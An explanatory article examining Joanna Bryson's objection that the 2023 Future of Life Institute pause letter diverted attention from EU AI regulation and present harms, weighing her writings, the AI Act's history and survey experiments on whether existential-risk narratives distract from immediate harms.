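# Joanna Bryson's criticism of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training

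## The pause letter and what Bryson said about it

Joanna Bryson, Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, criticized the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The objection attributed to her is that the letter drew attention away from regulation already under way, such as the EU AI Act, and from harms that AI was already causing.

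The letter came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 against large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4, then its newest large language model. At the time, EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, which the European Commission had proposed two years earlier.

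### The letter's demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by running very large amounts of data through it, before customers use it, so the request did not affect GPT-4, which was already in use. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. The laboratories would be the first to enforce it, but if they could not arrange a pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. FLI did not say which governments should do this, or under what legal power.

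During the six-month pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, with outside experts auditing and overseeing the work. Systems that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in criminal courts and a very demanding one for software. In a note, FLI cites as precedent a considerably weaker standard from the OECD's AI Principles, under which AI systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk. Meanwhile, research would shift from building ever-larger models to making existing ones more accurate, interpretable and robust.

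FLI also asked developers to work with policymakers on seven measures of governance:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar methods for telling real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical research on AI safety
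- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

No item on the list refers to a law then in preparation, and the letter never mentions the EU AI Act. That omission gives the objection some support in the text. But the list is a fairly long request for regulation, so nobody can fairly say the letter ignores regulation.

FLI presented the dangers as four questions. It asked whether humans should let machines flood information channels with propaganda and falsehoods, automate all jobs, including fulfilling ones, develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outwit and replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. The first two questions concern harms that had begun or were foreseeable, while the last two concern existential risk, the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future. The questions leave out discrimination, surveillance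 and wrongful automated decisions, which take up much of the literature on present harms. FLI considered the matter urgent because laboratories were in what it called an out-of-control race to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".

*AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) reported more than 1,000 signatories on 29 March. FLI's copy of the letter from 5 May gives 27,565, and *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) put the total above 30,000 a year after publication. The earliest counts are somewhat uncertain because FLI had to remove false signatures, including those of Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The genuine signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, whose foundation backs FLI.

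### What FLI did not ask for

FLI answered questions about the letter on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), which narrows the request. The pause was meant for a very small group of developers, the only ones able to train anything beyond GPT-4. FLI was not asking for a general halt to AI research and development or for the withdrawal of systems already on the market. It proposed measuring "more powerful" by the amount of computation used in a training run, and suggested that the pause could apply above some threshold, without giving a number. It conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months.

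FLI also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited recombinant DNA research as a precedent, in which biologists halted experiments over possible hazards and then agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference on rules for continuing.

One question was whether FLI was unconcerned about present harms. FLI answered "Absolutely not" and named discrimination and bias, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, damage to labour, weaponisation and environmental degradation. It added that it had supported the EU AI Act, the proposed EU directive on AI liability and several American initiatives, and that it is possible to work on both present harms and advanced AI.

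This answers part of the objection, since FLI did not oppose European regulation and knew about algorithmic discrimination. But the answer appears in the FAQ, not in the letter that tens of thousands of people signed, and FLI notes that the FAQ does not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. FLI could also back the AI Act and still, through the letter, change what newspapers and ministers spent their time on. It did offer one piece of evidence that the letter drew attention towards existing work on AI ethics. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics principles they had already adopted.

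According to the FAQ, FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign, so they did not decide to leave out the AI Act.

### Bryson's background

Bryson came to AI from the study of behaviour. The author note to Haataja and Bryson (2023), *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, lists two degrees in psychology, from Chicago and Edinburgh, and two in AI, from Edinburgh and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between degrees, Bryson worked for five years as a professional programmer, and said in *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), a Carnegie Council podcast interview, that the experience was very useful later on. Bryson's CV (2025) dates the MIT doctorate to 2001. Bryson then spent seventeen years in the computer science department at the University of Bath before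 taking up the post at the Hertie School in February 2020.

According to SCAI's *Joanna J. BRYSON* (2023), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, Bryson saw as a doctoral student that AI with humanlike features confuses people about what it is. This led to her first publication on ethics, "Just Another Artifact", in 1998. The title reflects a position she has kept since. She holds that AI is an artefact, something people design and make, and that its makers and users are responsible for it.

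The other is the UK Principles of Robotics. British research councils invited Bryson to a retreat on robot ethics in 2010. The retreat produced five principles, and Bryson became one of their main authors. In *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, Bryson (2024) calls them the first national-level "soft law" on AI, meaning guidance without legal force. The second principle says that designers and operators should make AI comply, as far as practicable, with existing laws and fundamental rights, including privacy. The fourth says that nobody should design a system to deceive vulnerable users, and that a system's machine nature should be transparent. Bryson had therefore endorsed the idea that existing law applies to AI more than a decade before the letter appeared. People who agreed on that point could still disagree about a pause. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics who also helped write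 the principles, signed the letter.

### Bryson's statements in 2023

No known statement by Bryson names the pause letter, though one may exist on social media. Any account of the objection therefore has to reconstruct it from Bryson's wider work of 2023. Some of the remarks that sound most like a reply to FLI predate the letter.

In early March, before the letter appeared, the Hertie School collected comments that Bryson had given to New York Magazine, Deutsche Welle, Euronews and other outlets after the arrival of ChatGPT. Bryson told Deutsche Welle that the rules she and others had recommended for about a decade were still enough. She was talking about plagiarism and attempts at deception with a chatbot, and OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-4, but out of context the remark reads like a rejection of emergency measures. Bryson also gave a talk called "AI Is Our Product" at a European industry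 meeting on chatbots in March. Her *Media* page gives only the month, so the talk may have come before or after the letter.

Bryson's first securely dated appearance after the letter was a lecture at Bielefeld University on 20 April, four weeks after FLI had asked for new protocols. The announcement, Universität Bielefeld's *Wer von den Möglichkeiten profitiert, die KI bietet* (2023) ("Who benefits from the possibilities that AI offers"), lists the lecture's subjects as the transparency of AI systems and the governance of the companies that make them. Bryson also planned to discuss how to put into practice the commitments governments had already made in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the same principles that FLI believed its letter had helped along. This focus on existing commitments fits the objection well, but Bryson might have chosen the same subject without the letter.

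Also in April, Bryson and six co-authors published a study of lobbying in EU merger control. Bryson (2023) writes in *Posts in 2023* that they examined all complex merger cases from 2005 to 2020 and found evidence that companies pile up expert economic submissions to exploit the regulator's limited capacity. The study isn't about existential risk, but it does show that Bryson was thinking that spring about how others can use up regulators' limited time.

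The text closest in subject to the pause letter is Haataja and Bryson's article on the European Parliament's version of the AI Act. Meeri Haataja runs Saidot, a company that sells tools for AI governance. The two wrote between the committee votes of May 2023 and the full Parliament's vote, due in June. They described the legislative process as "nearly completed" and said they hoped to influence the outcome. They also corrected a commentator who had claimed in mid-May that the Act would ban foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Bryson was therefore answering public claims about AI policy in these weeks when they concerned the Act.

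Bryson's post of 31 May may be a reaction to the Statement on AI Risk rather than to FLI's proposal. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published that statement, a one-sentence warning about extinction with its own signatories, the day before. On 27 June Bryson spoke on the programme Redefining AI about how technology affects governance, political polarisation and inequality.

In the summer, Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* argued that the world needs to create a central AI agency soon, with both political and technical capacity, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Bryson wrote partly from experience. In 2020 Germany had nominated her to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. According to the article, its steering committee spent its first three years treating the governance of AI as a subject its experts could not study. The article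 suggests that Bryson was not content with the existing rules. New and capable regulatory authorities are also the first item on FLI's list, so the two sides wanted something similar here. But the article does not suggest that laboratories should stop training while governments build the agency.

The Carnegie Council recorded its interview with Bryson on 26 September 2023 and released it the following April. In it, Bryson discussed the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that was already in force, and described AI as an extension of corporate intelligence, not an entity anyone could befriend. The article for the *Weizenbaum Journal*, Bryson's fullest account of EU digital law from this period, went online early as a preprint in January 2024 because of the last-minute debate over the AI Act.

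Other critics did address the letter directly. FLI's first note cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, but its authors also objected to the letter. One of them, Emily Bender, called it "dripping with AI hype" while agreeing with parts of its policy list, and Arvind Narayanan, who had written with Bryson on bias in language data, thought it would make existing harms harder to tackle, as Hendrix reported. The closest match to the objection attributed to Bryson comes from Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, who told TUM (2023) on 3 April that the letter "consumes much attention which would be better directed to other issues", and that nobody could enforce such a moratorium worldwide.

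## Bryson's claim that regulation was already under way

Bryson's objection to the pause letter rests on an argument that she never set out in one place, though her writing from 2023 to 2025 supports most of it. The argument is that law governing AI exists or is nearly complete, that it works by placing duties on companies and letting authorities check whether they meet them, and that governments and experts should therefore work on finishing and enforcing that law rather than on a pause. Bryson argues at length that the law exists and that duties on companies work, but her preference for this approach over a pause is an inference.

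Bryson also helped to shape the AI Act, so she knows the process well and has a stake in the law she is defending. In *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025), a conference volume from Trier, she recalls writing a two-page list of advice for the head of the European Commission's expert group on AI and answering the Commission's consultations. A German official then took her documents into the negotiations.

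### The laws already in force

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in full since 2018. Bryson writes in the *Weizenbaum Journal* that it requires explicit consent and openness about how companies collect and process personal data. People can correct mistakes in their data and have fully automated decisions reviewed. The GDPR affects AI because many AI systems learn from personal data or use it to make decisions. Bryson compares personal data to airspace, which nations had to defend only once there were aircraft.

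Events in the spring of 2023 strongly supported this part of the argument. The technology news site TNW reported that France, Spain and Italy had opened investigations into ChatGPT over data privacy, and that Italy had temporarily banned it. Italy had thus used existing law to take a leading chatbot off its market while FLI was still asking laboratories to stop training voluntarily. But the investigations concerned privacy, not how capable a future model might be or whether its developers could control it.

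Bryson does not think the GDPR is enough to protect people from manipulation. In the Trier volume she cites the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump, when different voters saw different online advertisements and nobody kept the public record that election law, at least in Britain, required. The EU responded with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which began to take effect in 2023 and covers user profiling, targeted advertising and the systems that recommend content.

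The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with the market power of the largest digital companies. It contains no test for AI models and affects AI mainly by constraining the companies that supply it. Bryson at first doubted the need for the DMA and would have preferred more support for the Commission's existing competition department, but its flexibility won her over. Sanctions can become heavier, as far as breaking up a company, or lighter as the company shows that it complies.

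Bryson ranks the AI Act below these laws. The *Weizenbaum Journal* article calls it "almost an afterthought" and suggests, perhaps half in jest, that it was a decoy to keep lobbyists away from the DSA and the DMA. This changes the objection somewhat, because a letter published in March 2023 could not have delayed two laws that EU legislators had adopted in 2022. At most, it could have distracted the people who had to enforce them.

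### A recommender system under the DSA

Suppose a video platform chooses each user's next clip based on what that user has already watched. Under the DSA, the company has to make the first assessment of the risks this system creates, for example that it infers users' religion or health and steers them towards particular clips or advertisements. The company then has to address those risks and report on matters such as how it moderates content.

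Bryson says the authorities "check the work" through occasional inspections, which may follow an incident or come without one. They cannot trace every process inside the company, and she says the law does not ask them to. In her Carnegie Council interview, she said they want to know how the company profiles European users, what determines its recommendations, and how it targets advertisements. They also want to know whether all this complies with the GDPR, so that nobody is targeting people by protected characteristics such as ethnicity. The DSA imposes its most extensive duties, including a yearly independent audit, only on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

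In September 2023, Bryson thought the approach was working. She had just come from a closed meeting and said that most companies were responding to their obligations. TikTok had set up a European office, and Facebook was reorganising so that it could answer regulators' questions. But Elon Musk had stripped Twitter of its capacity to comply, and Bryson thought the EU might eventually have to block services that broke the law. Her account is one well-placed person's impression from the first months of the DSA.

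The example also shows a limit of the DSA, whose checks apply to a service that people already use. FLI was worried about models that did not yet exist, and this procedure would not let an inspector halt a training run.

### The AI Act in the spring of 2023

In March 2023 the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The Council, which represents the member states, had adopted its version in late 2022. Parliament's committees were still working on theirs and hoped to agree by 26 April, but they didn't vote until May. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to negotiate a common text. Haataja and Bryson expected them to finish before the end of the year.

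Bryson values the Act for treating software as a product. Under product law, a manufacturer must follow the good practice of its industry and avoid known bad practice. When one company finds and publishes a safer method, its competitors have to keep up, so the standard rises without a new law. This is Bryson's answer to the complaint that legislation is too slow for AI. However, a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that other scholars count the draft Act's reliance on "1980s product safety regulation" among its "severe weaknesses".

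Haataja and Bryson gave Parliament's amendments a mixed review. They praised Parliament for:

- separating "deployers", the organisations that put an AI system to use, from the ordinary people who use it
- giving individuals and groups a right to complain, and a right to an explanation of a decision
- making any company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, such as recruitment, responsible for the result
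- requiring developers of foundation models to manage risks, evaluate their models and document them for the companies that build on them

Haataja and Bryson objected to duties that had little to do with AI itself. Under Parliament's text, an employer using recruitment software would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights and reach an agreement with workers' representatives. They considered these steps good practice for any hiring, with or without software. If the duties applied only to AI, companies would claim that their products were not AI.

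Haataja and Bryson worried most about a new exemption from the high-risk category, which covers systems that make or influence life-changing decisions. A company could decide for itself that its system posed no "significant risk of harm" and send the regulator a one-page letter saying so. The regulator would then have three months to object. Haataja and Bryson feared that, with heavy duties and such an easy exemption, the law would be used as a weapon against a few hand-picked companies, probably after the harm had happened, and ignored by everyone else. Bryson later cited Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, as an example of the harm a small company can do. The adopted Act kept a version of the exemption in Article 6.

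This fear helps explain why a pause might not have appealed to Bryson. FLI aimed its request at the handful of laboratories able to train models more powerful than GPT-4, while Bryson wanted ordinary diligence from every supplier. The difference is smaller than it looks, because in the Trier volume she accepts that for generative AI, which produces text or images, it is appropriate to place special duties on only the very largest companies.

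### An agency modelled on the IAEA

Bryson did not claim that adequate regulation was under way outside the EU. Backovsky and Bryson called the global governance of AI "deeply dysfunctional", with UNESCO, the OECD and other bodies competing for influence and none of them equipped for the job. They modelled their central agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because it has the expertise to audit public and private installations and its secretariat is independent enough to contradict powerful members. In 2003 its director general told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, contradicting the United States.

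Governments could give these powers to the Global Partnership on AI or build a new agency out of existing bodies. Backovsky and Bryson saw the IAEA's history as a reason to act quickly. The agency had years to build expertise before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and an AI agency would need similar time to mature before it had a treaty to enforce.

They answered the objection that software spreads more easily than uranium by arguing that AI also depends on physical infrastructure, and that American export controls on advanced chips already resemble the controls on nuclear equipment. The comparison remains popular and disputed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the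 nuclear framework inflates expectations and "distracts from practical, sector-specific governance". This is close to Bryson's complaint about the pause letter, but here it applies to her own proposal.

### The gap for general-purpose AI

Bryson's argument is weakest on what the law under way covered. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the Commission's original draft "effectively exempted" developers of general-purpose AI from several requirements. The draft classed a system as high-risk according to its intended use, so a system with no specific intended use, such as ChatGPT, fell outside the category. FLI wanted to pause the training of systems of this kind.

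The foundation was announcing a policy brief by a group of AI experts who wanted the Act to close this gap. One of them was Timnit Gebru, an author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and a critic of the pause letter. The group argued that general-purpose models carry risks that nobody can deal with properly at the point of use, so the law must also cover the models' original developers. Haataja and Bryson accepted transparency duties for these developers but held that a risk's severity depends on the application. Gebru's group was closer to FLI than Bryson was, at least on where regulation should begin.

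However, the Council's version of late 2022 supports Bryson's claim that legislators were dealing with the gap before FLI published the letter. It treated a general-purpose system as high-risk if someone could put it to a high-risk use. Haataja and Bryson thought this far too broad, since it would cover every truly general system.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not present the pause as an alternative to legislation either. Its *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments dated 12 April, uses the draft AI Act as a model. It proposes compulsory outside audits based on the Act's "conformity assessments", the checks that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale, and notes that the United States had only a voluntary framework. The letter had asked only for liability, but the brief asks for strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, who would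 have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

FLI's brief went beyond the EU draft in one respect, proposing that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment. This would add a check before training, not just before sale. FLI argued that a pause would give governments time to build such controls. Stuart Russell gave the same reason for signing in the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about*, saying that the technology was moving fast and the regulation to go with it did not exist. His claim about regulation was wrong for privacy and online platforms, but largely right for the training of powerful general-purpose models.

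### Whether the letter changed the law

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act, including its two lead negotiators, published their own letter. They disagreed with some of the "more alarmist statements" in FLI's letter but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They wrote that the Act was meant for specific high-risk uses and that general-purpose systems needed a complementary set of rules. They promised to write rules for foundation models within the Act, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to call a global summit.

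This counts against the idea that the law under way was sufficient, since the people writing it did not think it was. It is weaker evidence that FLI caused the change, because the members said the arrival of powerful AI in public use and its rapid improvement over the previous year had prompted them to reflect. *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, a discussion announcement from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, likewise credits ChatGPT with forcing the EU to rethink the Act.

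The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists a strengthened EU draft first among the developments since the letter. But Parliament would have amended the draft in those six months anyway, and the Council had already extended it to general-purpose AI. The letter may have added some urgency. The same press release quotes Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complaining that "No new laws have passed". This was a fair comment on a process that Haataja and Bryson had called nearly complete.

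Bryson agrees that the events of 2023 changed the Act, but she does not think it needed changing in this way. In the Trier volume she writes that worries about generative AI and human-level AI "got shoehorned into the Act in the mayhem of 2023". She had already been considering such systems when she discussed regulation, and she suspects large companies of trying to make the field too expensive for smaller rivals.

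### The Act since 2024

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In the volume edited by Raue and colleagues, the Commission official Irina Orssich explains that under the Act, all developers of general-purpose models must meet light transparency requirements, and developers of very capable models must also manage the risks. The Act presumes that a model is very capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. FLI had suggested this type of threshold for the pause. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate models, investigate possible breaches and ask developers to correct them.

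These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years after the letter. The Act as adopted delayed fines for developers of general-purpose AI until 2 August 2026, so by December 2026 the full enforcement powers had applied for only four months, too short a time to show whether they work. In *From Definition to Regulation*, Bryson (2025) calls the Act "a rock-solid piece of legislation". But in the Trier chapter she worries about enforcement and about whether the Commission is searching widely enough for oversight staff.

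Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force six days before that date and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment also tightened the law by banning apps that create fake nude images.

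Any argument that the AI Act is the better answer to present harms has to allow for such delays. The duties for the most powerful models, which Bryson considers shoehorned in, took effect on schedule. But the duties on hiring and other life-changing decisions, which she had supported from the beginning, will take effect more than six years after the Commission proposed them. Nothing suggests that the pause letter caused this delay.

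Until then, people wrongly rejected by recruitment software must rely largely on older law, including the GDPR's right to a review of fully automated decisions. Bryson says in the Trier volume that lack of enforcement has been a big problem with the GDPR. The review itself may also be of little use. According to an article in Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, the human checks in the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act risk "providing the appearance of oversight rather than its substance".

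## The claim that the letter diverted attention

People who call existential risk a distraction may mean that the public worries less about present harms, that regulators get less done, or that somebody intends one of these results. Each claim needs its own evidence. If newspapers had run fewer stories about biased hiring software after the pause letter, this would not show that the EU finished the AI Act later, or that FLI wanted a delay.

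Academic writers have mostly argued about attention in general. *AI and the falling sky*, a paper from the University of California, San Francisco, argues that existential risk makes good headlines and so draws attention away from immediate problems, such as how to share the risks and benefits of AI fairly. It also argues that technology executives have a conflict of interest when they lead the public debate on ethics. The philosophers Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) name Timnit Gebru, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg among those who consider existential risk a distraction. Clegg held this view while in charge of global affairs at Meta, which builds large AI models. This complicates the theory that AI companies spread fear of extinction to escape regulation, because a senior executive at one of them was playing that fear down.

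### What Bryson said about distraction

Bryson discussed the subject most fully in the Carnegie Council interview, six months after the letter. The interviewer asked who benefits when people describe AI as if it were human. Bryson began with those who sincerely believe AI is humanlike. People who worked with Elon Musk had told her that he really is afraid of AI. Others, she said, want power or immortality so badly that they may not know whether they believe in humanlike machines or are trying to make them real.

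Bryson then said that some people "are or were just trying to distract regulators". She suspected that companies had timed the release of generative AI with the EU's work on the AI Act in mind, but acknowledged that she might be "overly paranoid". She said that some of those involved might believe that generative AI could turn into a person, but that more of them might expect it to confuse and distract everybody, "which it did". She immediately corrected herself, saying that it had not done this to everybody.

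Bryson said fairly firmly that some people meant to distract regulators, but she named nobody and was tentative about the timing. She said in passing that the distraction had worked, but gave no example of a regulator who had lost time. She did not say that the public had stopped caring about present harms. She thought the release of generative AI had distracted people, and FLI wanted to slow that activity down, so even if her suspicion about the companies were right, it would not count against FLI.

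The suspicion is based on little more than timing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about a week before the Council adopted its version of the Act. But the Act took more than two and a half years to get from the Commission's proposal to a political agreement, so any major release in that time would have coincided with some stage of the process. If a company did hope to weaken the Act this way, the plan failed, because Parliament responded by adding duties for foundation models.

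Elsewhere in the interview, Bryson said that some people who wanted to avoid regulation had proposed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so that scientists would write reports and politicians would have "no obligation to do anything for decades". This was one reason she preferred the nuclear model, on which she found herself agreeing with Sam Altman. FLI's letter does not fit this tactic well, since it called for new authorities with oversight powers.

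### The post of 31 May 2023

Bryson's Twitter post of 31 May 2023 seems to tie her more closely to the letter. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) cites the post by its opening words, "The letter was published to coincide with…", which readers could easily take for a comment on the pause letter.

The claim about timing in Bryson's post of 31 May is almost certainly about the Statement on AI Risk. The same words open a sentence in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a news report from the day before. DW wrote that the statement's release coincided with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where it expected politicians and technology leaders to discuss AI regulation. The council's joint statement (2023) confirms that the ministers met in Luleå on the day of Bryson's post. The pause letter was ten weeks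 old by then. Bryson was probably quoting DW or another outlet that used the same agency text, so the claim came from journalists.

DW also gives a reason why someone might have been suspicious of the Statement. Altman, who signed it, had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the AI Act, then partly retracted the threat. But Altman did not sign the pause letter. On the day of Bryson's post, FLI sent its subscribers a newsletter, *Progress on the EU AI Act!* (Jones, 2023), which led with the news that the Act had passed another stage in Parliament. FLI would hardly have led with that news if it were trying to distract people from the Act.

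### How companies use up a regulator's time

In April 2023, Bryson, Marlene Jugl and five others published "Spamming the Regulator", a study of lobbying in merger cases. It gives better evidence that regulators can be distracted than Bryson's remarks about generative AI do. The study covers the European Commission department that decides whether large companies may merge. The department's officials work to legal deadlines, and the merging companies may send them economic assessments by hired experts, which take time to read and check. If a company sends enough of them, the officials may run out of time and judge the merger more favourably than it deserves.

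The paper applied both statistical and qualitative methods to its merger cases. It found evidence of the strategy and signs that companies may have been learning it over the years. It also proposed remedies.

The study is not about AI or the pause letter, and only part of its reasoning applies to the letter. Officials in Brussels working on the AI Act also had limited time, and many people wanted it. But the Commission has to deal with what a merging company submits, whereas nobody had to answer FLI's letter, which was addressed to AI laboratories. The reasoning would apply more closely to a company that flooded the negotiators with technical papers on the AI Act.

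### Fixed and growing attention

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose own work leans towards existential risk, replies to the diversion claim in general. He classes Bryson's post among "conspiracy theories", by which he means claims that people raise fears about advanced AI to distract from real problems. The label is harsh for a post that seems to repeat a news report, and it does not reflect the doubts Bryson expressed in the interview, but it fits the unqualified claim that somebody planned the distraction. Häggström also observes that the complaint is mostly one-sided, since researchers on existential risk seldom ask those who study present harms to keep quiet.

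He more usefully points out that the total attention given to AI may or may not be fixed. Suppose officials in a ministry spend 100 hours a month on AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on existential risk. An open letter then makes the news, and they start spending 50 hours on existential risk. If the total stays at 100 hours, the time spent on present harms falls from 80 hours to 50. But if the minister decides that AI matters more and raises the total to 150 hours, the time spent on present harms rises to 100.

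If the total rises to 130 hours, the ministry spends as many hours on present harms as before, because the total has grown by exactly as much as the time spent on existential risk. Above 130, it spends more hours on present harms, although their share may still fall. At 150 hours the share falls from 80 per cent to 67, so a critic could cite the smaller share and a defender could cite the additional hours.

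Whether the letter diverted attention probably depends on whose attention is at stake. A newspaper can print more about AI by printing less about something else, but a parliamentary committee with a deadline and a small staff has less room to expand its work on AI, at least for a few months, so Bryson's concern is most plausible there.

### Evidence from 2023

Häggström cites two early studies. In one, from December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk side, examined how attention to AI's present harms had changed since the spring. He looked at government policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants.

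Most of the evidence suggested that present harms got more attention after the letter. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

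The search data were more mixed. Grunewald used a simple causal model to try to account for the general rise in interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series usually varies, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3, though people also search for copyright for reasons unrelated to AI. For most other topics, the estimate was too close to zero to show whether searches rose or fell.

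The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 gives the diversion claim more support. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This may have been a sensible division of labour, but it meant ministers at the summit spent less time on those harms.

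This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the pause letter. ChatGPT had made the whole subject more prominent, so attention to present harms and funding to address them might have grown even faster without the letter. Grunewald acknowledged that the evidence was weak, and Häggström concluded only that critics were too certain.

Friedrich ran an experiment with students for *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?* (2023). BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has published the project's abstract. Friedrich surveyed the students and made the dangers of advanced AI more prominent to some of them, who then expressed more support for solving the problems of AI ethics. Students who worried more about one set of problems also tended to worry more about the other. However, students answering a questionnaire can support work on both because they don't have to divide limited resources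 between them.

### The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on a much larger scale in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results.

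The experiment had four groups of participants. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group, the control, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across the three reading groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

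The headlines about existential risk did what one would expect. In the first experiment they raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and in the third by 0.25. For the diversion claim, the important figures are the effects of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
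|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05. The adjusted values account for how many tests Hoes and Gilardi ran. The only result that suggests distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk thought that immediate harms would have a smaller impact. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than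 existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination or misinformation. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the article's title does. In a University of Zurich press release, she said only that people do not automatically lose sight of today's problems when they discuss distant ones.

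The experiments mostly do not test the other parts of the diversion claim. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but legislators have limited time, so an hour spent on one amendment is lost to others. Hoes and Gilardi also chose the headlines themselves, so the experiments could not show whether the pause letter led editors to print less about other subjects. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor approximation of months of news coverage.

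A survey of research, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), reaches a similar judgement. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites the opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

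### Why people signed

FLI did want to change what people paid attention to, as its president, Max Tegmark, told Albergotti (2023) in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He mainly wanted people to be able to discuss a slowdown without fear of looking like scaremongers, and was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He wanted to slow the riskiest development so that policymaking could catch up, and proposed an American agency that would approve AI systems much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said the letter had led to hearings in the US Senate.

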